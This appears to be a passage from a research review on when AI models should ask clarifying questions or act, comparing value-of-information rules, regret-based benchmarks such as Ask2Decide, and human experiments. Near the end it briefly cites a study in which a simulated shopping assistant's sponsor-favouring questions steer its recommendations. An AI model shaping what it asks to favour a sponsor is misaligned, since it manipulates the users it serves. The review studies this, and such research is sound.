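Errors in the probabilities an assistant assigns to possible objectives change how much it asks. Suppose it considers only w = 0.8, where A is best, and w = 0.2, where B is better than A by 2.8. If the right probability for w = 0.2 is 30%, the question "A or B?" is worth 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.84. An overconfident assistant that puts the probability at 5% would value the same question at 0.14. If asking carried a penalty of 0.5, it would choose A without asking.

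The third step can make a useless question look valuable. Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities after each possible answer must average out to the probability before the question. Neither system enforces this, because the model estimates the weights again from scratch. Suppose the assistant starts with 50% on each weight, so A is worth 5, and considers asking about the person's favourite colour. If the model would move to 70% on w = 0.8 after any answer, A would then appear to be worth 6.2, and the question would appear to add 1.2.

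Inaccurate scores can also cause a model to miss a useful question. REVOIR has the model grade its own draft answer against each intention. A model that gives every draft 8 out of 10 under every intention would calculate that no question could improve the answer.

Dong and colleagues checked one of these estimates, the probabilities, and found them reasonably accurate when the model was guessing an animal but less accurate when it was diagnosing a disease, where a mistake matters more.

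### Better than a confidence threshold, until questions get expensive

The same researchers tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. Two were versions of twenty questions, in which the system had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1 or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. In the third, it predicted which of three flights a user would prefer, given the user's five earlier choices. The fourth was online shopping, with details such as size and colour removed from the requests.

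They compared the value rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needs to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. They tried several fixed numbers of questions and several confidence thresholds, whereas the value rule needs only a penalty for asking.

The combined score for the two guessing games counts ten animals for each diagnosis. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value rule scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Always asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher, at 14.40, which makes sense when the penalty is so small. With a penalty of 0.05, the value rule scored highest, at 9.07, compared with 8.30 for the best fixed number of questions. On flights, the value rule earned the same reward with about 1.5 questions as the fixed rule did with four.

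A confidence threshold doesn't account for the stakes. In one diagnosis, the model reached 90% confidence in irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. It stopped there under the threshold rule, with the wrong answer, but under the value rule it kept asking and changed the diagnosis to constipation. In an animal guessing game with the same penalty per question, the model stopped much earlier under the value rule than under the threshold rule, because a wrong guess would do little harm.

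The results for Gemini show what happens as questions get more expensive:

| Price per question | Value rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.20 per question, the best alternative was never to ask. If the model's estimates were right, a system that asks only when a question is worth more than the penalty would do at least as well on average. Unless the result is due to chance, the model overestimated how much the answers would help. The size of the lead at 0.05 is also uncertain, because the paper's full results for the same model and penalty are 4.05 against 3.79.

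### Decision value against information gain

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested more directly how to value a clarifying question by comparing REVOIR with a variant called REIGN. Both use the same prompts and penalties for asking, but REVOIR values a question by how much it improves the answer, while REIGN values it by how much it reduces uncertainty. Both had to answer ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, where the answer depends on the version the person means. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

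With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and no chance for the user to correct the answer, the results were:

| Word budget | Gain measured by | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest | Answer quality | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| Tightest | Information | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| Loosest | Answer quality | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Loosest | Information | 9.1 | 0.536 |

For comparison, the model scored 0.495 when it answered immediately and 0.619 when it was given the right answer and only had to rephrase it.

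At the loosest budget, REIGN asked many more questions than REVOIR, and its answers were slightly worse. This is partly due to the choice of scale. REIGN counts removing all uncertainty as a gain of 1, while even perfect knowledge of the answer raised correctness by only about 0.12, so the same penalty per question has less effect on REIGN. Comparing runs with similar numbers of questions is fairer, and REVOIR then leads by about 0.01, both at two questions and at just over five.

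That lead is narrow given how often people disagree with the grader, which matched human annotators in 41 of the 57 cases where they preferred one of two answers. When the user could correct the assistant, REIGN's best score was slightly higher, at 0.577 against 0.569, but it took 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation instead of 3.6. So the evidence that decision value saves questions is much stronger than the evidence that it improves answers.

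REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks, in which users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

#### Acting first and waiting for a correction

REVOIR can also treat an action as a way to learn, because a person who gets the wrong answer may explain what they meant. Suppose there is a 70% chance that w is 0.8 and a 30% chance that it is 0.2, and that either a question or a correction reduces the value by 0.5. Asking "A or B?" first gives 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4.8 − 0.5 = 6.54 on average. Taking A and switching to B if the person objects gives 6.89, because only 30% of people need to correct the assistant. If A is irreversible, taking it immediately gives only 6.2, so the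 assistant should ask first.

When users could make corrections, REVOIR's questions at the loosest budget fell from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, and users made 1.3 corrections. Correctness rose slightly, to 0.562.

Some models avoided the choice between asking and guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed several possible answers, such as the actors in four versions of the film. With some reasoning enabled, its immediate answers scored higher than those of any system that asked questions. Listing answers is a hedge, like plan C, and the grader did not penalise the extra length. This works for a question about films, but not for a task such as booking a flight, where the assistant cannot carry out every option.

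### Asking about facts that change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants ask about the right things. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. A simulated person knows facts that the request and the records omit. An optimisation program calculates the minimax regret of leaving each fact unknown, considering only two cases, that the fact holds and that it doesn't.

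The loss is the fraction by which a plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. A plan that nobody can carry out has a loss of 1.

Suppose the shortest delivery route is 100 km, but the shortest one that gets the driver back by 10:00 is 120 km. The longer route works whether or not the driver has to be back by then, and is at most 20% longer than necessary, while the shorter one fails completely if the deadline applies. The regret of not knowing about the deadline is therefore 0.2.

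A fact can lower the best possible result without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so its regret is 0. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093. Many of the facts that change the best plan have a "twin", a similar fact about something else that doesn't. An assistant that reasons about its plan should learn far more of the facts that change the plan than of their twins.

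The four models that Tang and colleagues tested showed only a weak preference:

| Model | Facts that matter learned | Twins learned | Loss with all facts | Loss of first plan | Loss after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

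When given all the facts, the models planned fairly well, so most of the loss in their first plans came from what they hadn't found out. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks. Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

The models could revise a rejected plan up to twice, which reduced the loss considerably. GLM-5.3 Flash improved too, although it asked only 0.6 questions per task. A good final plan is therefore weak evidence that an assistant asks good questions.

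The benchmark is harder than many real conversations because the simulated person answers only questions about specific objects. "Are there any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, whereas a helpful colleague would probably mention the deadline. The results therefore show that the models are poor at working out which specific facts might matter. This is a hard problem in itself, because the assistant must first think of the possibility that a driver has to be back early, while the optimisation program already has both versions of every fact.

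A fact's importance can also depend on other facts. In one task, a 25-minute limit on rides had a regret of 0 on its own but 0.141 once the other facts were known, so an assistant that judges each question separately could easily skip asking about it.

### Answers that arrive too late

An assistant working through a long task must also decide when to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally takes. The assistant could not ask for the information, so the experiment measures the value of the answer at each point, not the assistant's skill at asking.

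On short tasks that used software tools, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed was:

| Missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Where to find the data | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Clarifying the goal helped a great deal when the assistant was 10% of the way through the task, but no longer helped by 70%. Gulati and colleagues attribute this to how much of the work depends on the missing information. If a user wants a CSV file and the assistant has already built everything around another format, it has to start again. Not knowing which data source to use does less damage at first, because the assistant can often find the right table by looking through the database.

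They also state that clarification after the midpoint leaves the assistant worse off than never asking. Their data support this in only some cases. On coding tasks, the success rate was 0.71 when goal information arrived 90% of the way through, and 0.46 without it. The groups are also small, and the goal figures in the table are based on 18 combinations of task and model. The advice to check the goal within the first few actions seems sound, but the exact cut-offs may not apply to other tasks.

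When the models could choose whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer sessions successfully, 3% compared with 11%.

A value-of-information rule can account for timing by subtracting the work that a late answer would waste. It then has to compare asking now with asking later, when the assistant may have found the answer itself. The rule of Dong and colleagues does not make this comparison, and in the cooking tasks REVOIR asked all its questions before acting.

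### How people choose between asking and acting

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether expected regret predicts what people do when they face the same decision. In their first experiment, 125 participants imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants could list everything, name only one kind of drink or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the length of the menu and whether the customer's preference was almost certain or completely open.

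With a long menu, participants asked more often when the preference was open. With a short one, uncertainty made little difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list everything instead. The researchers fitted a model in which

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−3.6 × (expected regret − 0.18)))

where expected regret belongs to the best available answer and a perfectly suited answer is worth 1. With the average fitted values, listing a long menu loses 0.32, so the formula predicts that 62% of people will ask when the preference is open. If the preference is almost certain, naming the likely kind of drink has an expected regret of 0.17, and the prediction drops to 49%. For a short menu it is 44% in both cases.

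The model matched how often people asked, and it did better than versions that ignored either uncertainty or the effort of answering. It was less accurate about the other answers, partly because participants favoured whichever kind of drink came last in the description. It also predicts that 34% of people would ask even if they had nothing to lose, so it probably shouldn't be applied far outside this experiment.

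A strict worst-case rule would not produce the pattern for long menus. Listing everything loses at most the effort of listing, however likely each preference is. Its maximum regret is therefore the same whether the preference is open or almost certain, so people following the rule would ask equally often in both cases.

The second experiment is harder to interpret. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act or ask after a request such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points when there was any uncertainty, but more uncertainty made no further difference. Adding a third equally likely cabinet raises the chance of opening the wrong one from 1/2 to 2/3, which raises expected regret but not the largest possible loss, so a worst-case rule would fit this result too. But when a mistake would be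 serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, ratings rose by only about 4.5 points, which is surprisingly little if people were guarding against the worst case.

Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act and only then compare the actions. That is plausible, but the participants only imagined the situations, and asking had no consequences for them. People may ask less in real situations where a question delays them or makes them look incompetent to a superior.

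### Simulated users and assumed prices

Most tests of these assistants use simulated users, who tend to be more helpful than real ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user, who has facts the assistant needs, in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The researchers then adjusted the simulated user to match people more closely and tested the four models with it.

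REVOIR's simulated users always explained what they had meant when they rejected an answer. If real users often say only that something is wrong, acting first and waiting for a correction is less valuable than the assistant calculates. REVOIR still performed well when simulated users ignored a question 20% of the time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also asked people to judge 89 conversations. People agreed with the simulated user on whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of them, but they accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected.

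The penalty for asking a question is mostly an assumption. Dong and colleagues set it at 0.05, which makes a correct diagnosis worth 200 questions and correctly identifying an animal worth 20. REVOIR's penalty in the cooking tasks was 0.0005, so satisfying every preference was worth 2,000 questions. When REVOIR answered ambiguous questions, the formula penalized a message only if it exceeded a word limit, so as written it would not penalize ten short questions.

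Setting the wrong penalty per question can matter a lot or very little, depending on the model. When Dong and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 in the animal game, Gemini went from 8.5 questions to 4.2, while GPT-4.1 went only from 11.8 to 11.5.

A fixed penalty for each question also ignores when the question arrives. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, separate the burden of interrupting someone from the burden of asking them a question. A question that arrives just after the person has typed a request interrupts very little, while the same question an hour later may pull them out of a meeting. Researchers would have to measure these burdens with real users, for example by finding out how much worse a result people will accept to avoid another question.

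### No direct test of a worst-case rule

The assistants in Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. both maximise expected value. Ask2Decide uses minimax regret only to grade the facts, and leaves for future work a baseline assistant that chooses questions by regret. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also grades assistants by regret, but it compares each conversation with a reference strategy and averages the results.

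*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* comes closest to testing how well an assistant judges when to ask. Its simulated shopping assistant asks another question if maximum regret is above 0.05. This check was very cautious. After a question that favoured the sponsor, the assistant could certify its choice in only four of the 16 cases where the sponsor's product really was the best choice. The simulation also leaves out the main difficulty, because the assistant needs no estimates from a language model.

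A direct test would give a worst-case rule and an expected-value rule the same intentions, predicted answers and prices, then compare their average and largest losses. Averages alone could hide the benefit of caution, because a rule with a low average loss can still leave a few people with large losses, as in the prenatal-testing study.

The worst-case rule would still depend on the model's beliefs. A language model can always generate another far-fetched intention, so the designer would need to exclude those below some probability, such as 1%. An overconfident model could then assign the person's true intention a probability below that limit, and the assistant would calculate a small maximum regret and act without asking.
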